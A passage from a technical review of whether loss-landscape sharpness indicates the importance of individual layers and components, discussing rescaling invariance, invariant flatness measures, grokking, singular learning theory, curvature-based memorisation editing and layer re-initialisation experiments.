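In image models the two routes contributed comparably for most of training, but in language models the confidence route dominated. When Singh and colleagues removed the confidence part of the update, the modified method outperformed AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, over the same number of steps. A low sharpness score can therefore result from overconfidence alone, a problem that also affects the experiments below.

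### From whole networks to single layers

The flat-minima hypothesis is that complete sets of weights at flatter minima do better on new data than those at sharper minima. The claim that sharper layers are more important is instead about the parts of one network, and it takes sharpness as a sign that a layer contributes more. Evidence for the flat-minima hypothesis therefore doesn't support the claim about layers.

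Consider a network with two layers of one weight each:

f = w1 × w2 × x

Let the input x be 1, the target 1, and the loss ½(w1 × w2 − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives zero loss. At such a solution, the curvature with respect to w1 is w2², and the curvature with respect to w2 is w1². At (1, 1), both are 1.

Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten moves the network to (10, 0.1). Its output is unchanged for every x, but the curvatures are now 0.01 and 100. At (0.1, 10) the curvatures are 100 and 0.01, so the ranking of the layers is reversed even though the function is the same.

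| Score | w1 at (1, 1) | w2 at (1, 1) | w1 at (10, 0.1) | w2 at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature H | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Expected rise in loss, noise of 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Expected rise in loss, noise of 10% of the weight | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| ½Hw² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual cost of deleting the weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting either weight makes the output 0, which always raises the loss by 0.5. The deletion score from the previous section, ½Hw², gives this value at both settings because multiplying a weight by any factor divides its curvature H by the square of that factor, leaving Hw² unchanged.

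The curvature of 100 still matters for rounding because the second weight now tolerates only much smaller errors, but neither weight has become more or less necessary.

### How general the problem is

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same trick works in realistic networks. Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying its input by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*, so we can multiply all the weights before a ReLU by *a* and divide those after it by *a* without changing the network's output. This divides the first layer's part of the Hessian by *a*² and multiplies the second layer's part by *a*². Similarly, we can multiply an attention module's value matrix by *a* and divide its output matrix by *a* without changing the result, apart from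 any bias terms.

Dinh and colleagues aimed their argument at the flat-minima hypothesis itself, and it affects each of the main definitions of flatness:

- *The volume of the low-loss region.* For these networks it is infinite at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat. In the two-weight example the region is a strip along the curve w1 × w2 = 1. It gets narrower further out, but its total area has no limit.
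- *The Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue.* Rescaling can make either as large as we like. In the example both rise from 2 to about 100.
- *The worst loss within a fixed distance*, which Keskar and colleagues used. Within 0.1 of (1, 1) the loss reaches only about 0.01. Within 0.1 of (10, 0.1) it reaches 0.5, because a step of that length is enough to delete the second weight.

Since the rescaled networks make identical predictions, they generalise equally well. None of these measures can therefore determine generalisation on its own.

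Defenders of flatness could reply that deliberate rescaling is not part of training, so the layer scales that training produces may still be meaningful. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies which solutions SGD reaches in an exactly solvable model, a stack of linear layers learning a linear rule from noisy labels. The model has perfect solutions at every sharpness above some minimum. SGD reaches the same sharpness wherever it starts, because it drifts towards the solutions where the gradient varies least from batch to batch.

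That degree depends on the labels. If the noise is equally strong in every output dimension, SGD reaches the flattest solution, and every layer contributes equally to the sharpness. If the noise is uneven, the solution can be arbitrarily sharp, and the last layer contributes a different amount from the others. They reproduced the sharpening in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. So the scales are not arbitrary, but in this model they reflect label noise as well as the task, which makes them a poor guide to what each layer does.

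### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The simplest repair is to make each perturbation proportional to the weight it disturbs. If weight w_i receives noise with standard deviation s|w_i|, the expected rise in loss is

(s²/2) × Σ H_ii w_i²

which is s² times the sum of the deletion scores. Rescaling a layer or a single neuron has no effect on it. The price is that a weight of exactly zero receives no noise at all, however sharply the loss curves around it.

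*Adaptive sharpness* applies the same idea to the worst case. It is the highest loss over all changes with Σ (d_i/w_i)² ≤ ρ², so large weights can move further than small ones. In the two-weight example, the worst rise is about ρ² at both settings. Rescaling individual weights in any way that preserves the output leaves the measure unchanged, but rotations that mix weights can change it.

The *Fisher–Rao norm* combines slopes with weights:

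(Fisher–Rao norm)² = average of (Σ g_i w_i)²

where g_i is the slope of the model's log-probability with respect to w_i. When rescaling multiplies a weight by a, it divides the slope by a, so the product stays the same. The sum measures how fast the log-probability changes as all the weights grow by the same percentage. This is reasonable for comparing whole networks but useless for ranking layers in a plain ReLU network. Without biases or skip connections, enlarging any one layer by 1 per cent enlarges the output by 1 per cent, so every layer would get the same score.

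*Relative flatness*, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies to one chosen layer:

relative flatness = Σ (w_s · w_t) × trace(H_st)

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons s and t in the layer, w_s is the list of weights entering neuron s, and H_st is the part of the Hessian that links the two lists. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. For a layer with a single weight, the score reduces to Hw², which is 1 for both layers of the example at both settings. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, note that the score is invariant to rescaling neurons and to rotations. The theory connecting the score to generalisation assumes that small changes in a layer's features do not change the correct label, and that the training examples' features are representative of new data. A network can be flat and still generalise poorly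 if it sorts its training examples into perfect clusters but puts new examples in the wrong ones. Researchers usually compute the score for the last layer only, so it does not rank layers either.

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a fair comparison between layers with very different scales, such as convolution and normalisation layers. Their *influence measure* for a given input is

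influence = ∇f G⁻¹ ∇fᵀ

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights being disturbed and G is their Fisher information for that input. (When G has no inverse, they use a generalised one.) It gives the largest possible ratio between the squared change in the loss and the squared distance that the output probabilities move. They prove that it is invariant to any smooth, reversible change in how one writes the perturbation, a much wider class than rescaling.

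That invariance turns out to remove most of the differences between layers. Take a classifier with two classes, let p be the probability of the correct one, and let z′ be the slope of the logit difference with respect to some weight. The squared slope of the loss is (1 − p)²z′², and the Fisher information is p(1 − p)z′². Their ratio is

influence = (1 − p)/p

Only z′ depended on the choice of weight, and it cancels. With more classes, the same result holds for every layer that can shift all the logit differences independently. Shu and Zhu scored each layer of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and saw stable patterns across the layers, as we would expect from this algebra. The measure is better suited to comparing inputs. It picked out artificial outliers among handwritten digits with higher precision than the plain gradient.

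*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher information and H is the Hessian, and proves that it is invariant to smooth changes of the weights that preserve the function. This measure has a similar limitation, because when G equals H, as is nearly true for a model whose probabilities match the data, the trace is the number of weights.

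In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of both matrices and add a small constant to G, which breaks the exact invariance. With a constant of 0.01, the two-weight network scores 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.5 at (10, 0.1). They acknowledge that their estimator is only approximately invariant, but report that it tracked generalisation better than the ordinary trace on two small image tasks.

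### Networks that end up sharper and better

Researchers can avoid the objection of Dinh and colleagues by testing the flat-minima hypothesis with measures that rescaling does not change. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) did this with image classifiers. The training methods were plain training, *weight decay* (which shrinks all weights slightly at every step), *augmentation* (which randomly rotates and crops the training images), and each of these three with SAM. Every method used the same ten starting points and saw the examples in the same order. The table gives the averages for ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Higher values in the last two columns mean sharper minima.

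| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Gap between training and test accuracy (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 28.1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay + SAM | 80.2 | 19.8 | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

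The flattest networks performed worst, and SAM made networks sharper by both measures. The sharper networks were also more robust to corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

There were exceptions. On the harder CIFAR-100 set, weight decay raised sharpness without improving accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent while lowering the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Among networks trained without regularisation, the flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. The trend across training methods can therefore be the opposite of the trend within one method.

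They attribute sharpness to the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a smaller experiment that supports this, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but the minima became sharper as the space for the boundary shrank. When they randomised the labels instead, the networks had to memorise individual points, which produced much sharper minima and poor generalisation. Sharpness can therefore come from memorisation or from a rule that needs a precise boundary.

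Confidence may also explain the CIFAR-10 results. Test accuracy plus the gap gives training accuracy, which was essentially 100 per cent for the plain networks and about 98 per cent for those trained with augmentation and SAM. Both sharpness measures in the table approach zero as a network becomes certain of its answers on the training data. Some of the plain networks' apparent flatness may therefore be the overconfidence that Singh and colleagues describe, as these networks were the most overconfident in the comparison.

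### Is flatness necessary or sufficient for generalisation?

*Grokking* allows a cleaner test because the network fits the training data and generalises at different times. It learns its training examples perfectly, does badly on new ones for a long period, and then fairly suddenly starts to get them right. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number.

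Han and colleagues tracked a two-layer transformer through this process. Relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and dropped steeply as generalisation began. They tested whether the drop mattered by training networks on ordinary tasks with an extra reward for sharpness, then removing it partway through. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness was 2,210 just before they removed the reward and 1.91 at the end of training. Test accuracy was low at first and rose after they removed the reward. When they kept the reward throughout, accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, compared with a best of about 78 per cent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 38 and 43 per cent.

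For comparison, they also penalised the tight clustering of each class's features that often accompanies generalisation. That penalty left accuracy unchanged, so not every interference with training causes a delay.

Han and colleagues conclude that flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, and sometimes omit "potentially", but their results support a weaker claim. The sharp networks still generalised, though less well, since their 60 per cent accuracy is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The reward also conflicts with the training loss, because it is effective only while the network is uncertain, so it may do harm in ways unrelated to sharpness. The recovery also relied partly on standard regularisation that they applied after removing the reward.

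Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, used SAM to push grokking networks towards flatness. The networks were one- and two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 or 113 with 30 per cent of the possible pairs. A run counted as generalising once both training and validation accuracy passed 99 per cent. Without weight decay, SAM produced by far the flattest networks, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but none of the 180 runs generalised. Their average validation accuracy was between about 28 and 45 per cent, depending on the setting. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some with SAM and some without, 99 per cent generalised, although their final minima were much sharper.

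SAM helped when weight decay was present. The largest speedup was fourfold, for a one-layer model learning addition modulo 97, which generalised after about 2,800 passes through the data instead of about 11,200. For two-layer models, the largest speedup was about twofold. Because each SAM step needs two gradient computations, SAM reduced total computation by roughly half in the best case and by almost nothing for the two-layer models.

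Harwani explains this using two small ReLU networks that both fit the training data for a simple rule, the product of the first two of d inputs, each +1 or −1. One network memorises the data, with a separate neuron for each training example. The other is more general, with one neuron for each combination of the two relevant inputs. Only one neuron is active for any input, and the trace of the Hessian is the same for both networks. With 10 inputs, 100 training examples and the weights at their simplest scale, the trace is 12. But weight decay strongly favours the general network, because the squared length of its weight vector is 16, compared with 9,200 for the memorising network.

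Harwani also shows that, for some weight scales, SAM pushes a network away from the memorising solution when ordinary gradient descent would stay there. This is a less convincing explanation for the speed-up, because in the same example the largest eigenvalue is 0.12 for the memorising network and roughly 1 for the general one, so at equal scale SAM should destabilise the general solution first.

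### The dispute over relative flatness

Harwani objects to the score that Han and colleagues used. For the last layer of a classifier, it takes the form

‖W‖² × average of (1 − ‖p‖²) ‖φ‖²

where W is the layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features entering it, and p is the vector of output probabilities. The score depends on how confident the network is. Suppose that there are two classes, that φ is 1, and that the two weights are 1 and −1. The first class gets a probability of 0.88, and the score is 0.42. Multiplying both weights by five leaves every classification unchanged but raises the probability to 0.99995, and the score falls to 0.0045, about ninety times lower.

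Both sides are right about invariance, because they mean different things by "the same function". Relative flatness is invariant to the rescalings of Dinh and colleagues, which preserve every output probability, whereas Harwani's example preserves only the choice of class. Changes that preserve only the class are more worrying for the grokking results, since confidence can shift a great deal during training. A fall in the score at the onset of generalisation could partly reflect rising confidence.

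However, a difference in measures does not explain the disagreement, because Harwani also computed relative flatness for the finished networks. For one-layer models learning addition modulo 97, the average was 27 without regularisation and as low as 0.06 with SAM alone, and all of these networks memorised. The average was 741 in the group that generalised fastest.

The runs with SAM alone show that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but Han and colleagues claimed only that it is necessary. The sharp networks that generalise do challenge that claim. However, Harwani measured sharpness at the end of training, often long after the networks had begun to generalise, and some had changed considerably by then. Among two-layer models with weight decay alone, nine out of ten runs passed the 99 per cent threshold, yet final validation accuracy averaged only 82 to 88 per cent. Those networks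 may have been flatter when they first generalised, so their final sharpness does not show that flatness was unnecessary at that point.

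## What flat and sharp directions in weight space encode

A direction in weight space changes many weights at once in fixed proportions, and it can be flat or sharp in the same sense as a minimum. We can learn something from a direction's flatness about the function the network computes, including how it responds to its inputs, whether or not flat minima generalise better.

### From weights to inputs

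A layer multiplies its weights by its input, which ties sensitivity to one to sensitivity to the other. Let the layer compute z = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. The weight W_ij multiplies x_j and adds the result to z_i, so the slope of the output with respect to W_ij is g_i x_j. In matrix form:

gradient with respect to W = g xᵀ, which has size ‖g‖ ‖x‖

gradient with respect to x = Wᵀg, which has size at most ‖W‖ ‖g‖

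Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

sensitivity to x ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × sensitivity to W

For the squared error ½(f − y)², where f is the output and y the target, the curvature (second derivative) with respect to a weight is the squared slope of f plus (f − y) times the second derivative of f. When the network fits the data exactly, the second term is zero and the curvature is just the squared slope. So if the loss is flat in W, and W is not too large, small changes in x change the output only slightly.

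The condition on W matters. In the two-weight network of the previous section, f = w1 × w2 × x, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) divides the first layer's curvature by 100, but the slope of f with respect to x stays at 1. The bound also does not hold in reverse, because if W is zero, the output does not depend on x but may still be very sensitive to changes in W.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) build on this inequality, which comes from earlier work by Ma and Ying, in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. They argue that sharpness measures *compression*, the degree to which a network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs. Their main score is the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input, averaged over inputs. A flatter minimum lowers the upper bound on this score, but this does not guarantee that sharpness and the score are correlated,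 so they tested whether they were. In VGG-11, an image classifier, both fell together late in training across several learning rates and batch sizes.

Comparisons between networks were less consistent. In some groups of 100 trained networks, the score rose as its ceiling fell, because the ceiling also depends on the size of the first layer's weights. Summing the sensitivities to every layer's input gave a consistently positive correlation. Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, the correlation appeared only after both quantities were normalised for scale, and a few model families remained far from the trend.

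Sharpness correlated better with compression than with the gap between training and test performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model should ignore a typo in a question but react to a change in its meaning, and low sharpness ensures only that the model ignores the typo. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that networks with low input sensitivity tended to generalise well across thousands of image classifiers. However, they measured changes in the output probabilities, and these changes shrink as a network becomes more confident. Changes in the logits predicted test performance less well, so confidence may explain part of their result.

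### Directions with zero curvature

Two directions can both have zero curvature but differ greatly in how far the weights can move along them. The table compares the losses w² and w⁴, which are both lowest at w = 0, with the constant loss of a weight that has no effect and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | Width of the region with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Width with loss below 10⁻⁸ |
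|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Unused weight | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If e is the loss we accept, the width shrinks as e^(1/2) for w², as e^(1/4) for w⁴, and not at all for the unused weight. The Hessian is zero for both w⁴ and the unused weight, so it can't distinguish them. Minima with zero-curvature directions are called *degenerate*, and neural networks have many of them. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes statistical learning in models with degenerate minima.

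Its central quantity, in the version for a single minimum, is the *local learning coefficient* λ. Let V(e) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within e of the minimum. As e shrinks,

V(e) ≈ c × e^λ × (log 1/e)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that makes only a minor correction. So λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. If the data constrain all d weights of a model quadratically, λ is d/2. For the loss (u + v)², λ is 1/2 although there are two weights, because only their sum matters.

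Halving e multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss. It is a more recent measure related to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description length. Rescaling the weights does not change λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Lau and colleagues proved this for smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. In the two-weight network, each layer considered alone has a λ of 1/2, both at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1).

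Nobody can measure V(e) directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Repeatedly take a small downhill step and add random noise, so that the samples follow a density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).
3. Compute nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Here L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, β controls how strongly the samples favour low loss, and γ sets the strength of the pull back towards w*. We can see why this works by ignoring the pull. If the volume of weights with excess loss below e grows as e^λ, the samples' excess losses have a density proportional to e^(λ−1) × exp(−nβe). Their average is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

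### The coefficient of a single attention head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score for components by sampling only one head's weights and holding the rest fixed. Their model was a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Some of its heads were *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Others had memorised common word sequences.

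Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by how their coefficients developed during training, and the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences had higher coefficients than heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or closing brackets. The coefficient therefore reflected how much information a head's weights held, which may differ from how necessary the head is.

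A component's score can depend on the data used to compute the loss. Two induction heads had almost equal scores on the training text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and other syntax.

Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values, because the true coefficients are unknown and a network in training is rarely at a minimum. The pull towards w* casts doubt on the order too. For a single direction with curvature H, the estimate is

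½ × nβH / (nβH + γ)

With their settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the layers of the two-weight network at (10, 0.1) would score about 0.0007 and 0.47, although the true value is 0.5 for both. At (0.1, 10) the scores would swap. The estimator therefore depends on scale, even though λ does not. When curvatures are small, the formula is nearly proportional to H, and its sum over all directions is close to a multiple of the Hessian trace. This may be why the coefficient and the trace gave similar final rankings of the heads, which were also close to the ranking under resample ablation. The coefficient showed development during training more clearly and stably than the trace did.

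*Structural Inference* (2025) extends this work to *susceptibilities*, which measure how a component's sampled loss changes when the data shifts slightly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry with the effects of ablation in a larger language model, Pythia-1B. They studied its 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training, on a task that requires closing nested brackets. On the finished model, the estimated coefficients and the effects of zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

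The correlation over the course of training is also limited evidence that Fisher information tracks the importance of individual components, because most of it came from a trend across the whole model. Changes in the trace of a component's Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median over all components still gave 0.50. The curvature with respect to scaling a component's output tracked that component's own ablation effect much more closely, with a correlation of 0.97. This is less surprising, since zero ablation scales the same output to zero.

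Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained weights. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. The team therefore restricted its measurements to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, the leading correction for the loss's departure from a quadratic shape changed the estimate by only about 0.03 per cent at a typical setting. So λ's main theoretical advantage over curvature, its ability to distinguish w⁴ from an unused weight, made almost no practical difference.

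### Removing the low-curvature part of the weights

Some of a model's abilities can depend on flat directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted these directions from MLP weights in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and found that the model lost some abilities and kept others.

Their method uses the gradient g xᵀ derived above, where g is now the gradient of the loss. The Fisher information of W is an average over products of g and x, which *K-FAC*, a standard approximation, splits into two smaller matrices: G, the average of ggᵀ, and A, the average of xxᵀ. If u is an eigenvector of G and v an eigenvector of A, the curvature in the direction uvᵀ is approximately the product of their eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues rewrote W as a sum of such directions, kept the sharpest ones until they had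 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model reproduced 3.4 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9 per cent. Accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. On one arithmetic word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

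Memorisation lies in flat directions, even though earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, because flatness here is measured on the loss averaged over many examples. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has its own private direction with curvature 100, and all of them share another direction with curvature 1. Averaged over the examples, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared one still has 1. A direction with low average curvature can therefore be vital to one example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related limit for curvature with respect to the input. In image generators, a split between the curvatures on training and validation data marked the shift to memorisation, but the curvature at a single image did not reflect its copy count.

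The deleted directions were jointly necessary for recitation, but the results are weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find them. Dropping the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which doesn't use curvature, left exact recitation at 3.0 per cent, with slightly better perplexity than the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorised random labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut recall of those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, but the curvature edit raised validation accuracy from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, while the singular-value edit raised it to 67.8.

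The edit also raised the language model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Unlike the deletion score ½Hw², the rule does not account for how much of W lies along each direction. Merullo and colleagues do not establish why the edit impairs arithmetic. The model may have memorised sums, or it may compute them with a precise mechanism that few other inputs use.

### Random noise that produces specialists

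Averaging over tasks can hide effects, just as averaging over examples can. Suppose task A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and task B has the loss ½(w + 1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0. Moving to w = 0.1 lowers A's loss by 0.095 and raises B's by 0.105, but the average rises by only 0.005. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 language models and measured how often accuracy on a task improved by a given margin. Across models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models improved more often. The noisy copies that did best on one task were often not the best on others, and Gan and Isola describe them as specialists scattered around the original weights.

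The measure of specialisation is 1 minus the average correlation between scores on seven tasks, calculated across 500 noisy copies. It rose with model size. But chance variation in test scores would be uncorrelated between tasks, so the measure could also be near 1 if most of the differences between copies were due to chance. A high value alone therefore does not establish that the copies are specialists.

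Gan and Isola found stronger evidence by generating thousands of copies, picking the 50 that scored highest on a small training set, and combining their answers to new questions by vote. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method scored 86.7 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Of the gain over the original model, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original had got wrong. Voting also improves models trained by conventional methods, so the 12.3 points do not measure the effect of noise on any single copy.

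The diversity of the training data seems to matter for producing specialists. In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves and then added noise to the weights. A network trained on many kinds of curve produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. A network trained only on straight lines already fitted it almost perfectly, and noise did not improve the fit. The average loss can therefore be flat even when perturbations have large effects on each task.

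### The dispute over basin broadness

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a blog post, argues that the Hessian is the wrong object to study. Let J be the matrix of slopes of every output, on every example, with respect to every weight. The Hessian of the loss then splits into two parts:

Hessian = Jᵀ × (second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs) × J + (slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs) × (second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights)

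According to the post, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs are uninformative because they describe only how the outputs compare with the targets, and J is the part that matters for generalisation. J is also the basis of the *neural tangent kernel*, JJᵀ, whose entries show how far a training step on one example would move the output on another.

The argument fits the evidence above. For squared error and a perfect fit, the Hessian is proportional to JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ. The eigenvalues alone show how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, but not which examples respond together, which is needed to tell a shared mechanism from a private one. The post acknowledges that J can also miss important components, because when a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) saturates inside an attention head, the slopes vanish even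 though the head may still be doing something important. The post suggests looking at activations in such cases.

A commenter replied that singular learning theory already resolves the problem. For the loss w^(2k), λ is 1/(2k), so it distinguishes w⁴ from w⁶ when the second derivative cannot. The theory also predicts which minima a Bayesian learner, one that weighs all possible weight settings by how well they explain the data, will prefer. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives the formula. To leading order, the learner favours the minimum with the smallest value of

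n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss counts 10 against it and the lower λ counts 69 in its favor, so learning favors this simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 115, so learning favors the minimum with the lower loss. The commenter concedes that ordinary training is not Bayesian but maintains that the theory's quantities are still relevant to it.

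The reply accounts for the degenerate directions that the Hessian misses, but it does not answer the post's main objection. Like the trace, λ is a single number for a whole model or component, so it does not identify which examples depend on a given direction. Computing λ on different kinds of data, as Wang and colleagues did with code, recovers some of that information.

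## Resetting, randomising and deleting whole layers

Instead of estimating a layer's importance from derivatives, researchers can reset, randomise or delete each layer in turn and measure the effect directly.

### Undoing the training of one layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced two tests for image classifiers. The first is *re-initialisation*, or resetting:

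1. Save the random weights from which training starts, then train the whole network.
2. Return one layer to its own saved weights and leave every other layer as trained.
3. Measure the error on test images, without any further training.

The second test, *re-randomisation*, differs only in step 2, where the layer receives new random weights drawn from the same distribution as the saved ones. Zhang and colleagues call a layer *ambient* if the error hardly rises and *critical* if it rises a lot. They set no numerical threshold because the two groups were easy to tell apart.

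During training, the rest of the network adapts to a layer's starting weights, even though these are no better or worse in themselves than new random ones. Suppose a weight starts at 1, training moves it to 1.1, and the next layer learns to rely on a positive signal. Resetting the weight to its saved value of 1 reduces the signal by 9 per cent, but a new draw might be −0.8, which reverses the sign. Resetting therefore tests whether the changes that training made to a layer are necessary. Randomising also removes whatever the rest of the network relied on in the layer's starting weights.

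The two tests gave very different results for a small network with three layers of 256 neurons and a final classification layer, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Randomising any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the resetting test, only the first layer was critical. Returning any later layer to its initial weights, including the classification layer, barely reduced accuracy.

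Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer moved during training, using both the typical change per weight and the largest single change, but neither obviously matched which layers tolerated resetting. Width and task difficulty mattered more. The later layers tolerated resetting better in wider networks, and the same trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs are harder to classify than digits. A layer can thus be ambient, or tolerant of resetting, because the network has more capacity than its task requires.

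### Residual networks

In plain convolutional networks, the critical layers were again near the input. In residual networks (ResNets), they were more spread out. A ResNet is divided into several stages of blocks, and each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. The first block of a stage changes the size of the representation, so its skip connection cannot pass the input along unchanged. Each stage behaved like a small network of its own, with the critical layers near its start.

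Most other blocks tolerated both resetting and randomising. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the skip connection carries most of the signal, so a block with random weights adds only a small disturbance. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand classes, more of these blocks were sensitive, especially in the smaller ResNets.

The table gives test error in per cent. The second column averages the error after resetting one block at a time, excluding the first block of each stage. The last two columns are for new networks trained with all of those later blocks either frozen at their random starting weights or left out.

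| Network and dataset | Intact | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The last column is the same for both networks because they differ only in the number of blocks per stage, so with one block per stage they are identical. For ResNet-152, having one block per stage means having 4 blocks instead of 50. On ImageNet, resetting one block adds 0.7 points of error on average, so each block is nearly unnecessary on its own, but doing without all 46 adds almost 10 points.

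Resetting all the ambient layers of a trained network at once also failed. Resetting every second one worked much better, and with a good choice of layers, about half of the network could be reset to its starting weights at once. Networks trained with the blocks frozen did far better than networks whose blocks were reset together after training, because the remaining layers could adapt.

Zhang and colleagues trained most of these networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations. The pattern held when they added both. Oddly, though, resetting many layers to their starting weights then did less harm than resetting them to their weights after the first pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, the layers were further from their starting weights after that pass than at the end of training, so resetting them to the early checkpoint changed them more than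 resetting them to their starting weights did.

### Measuring how far back a layer can go

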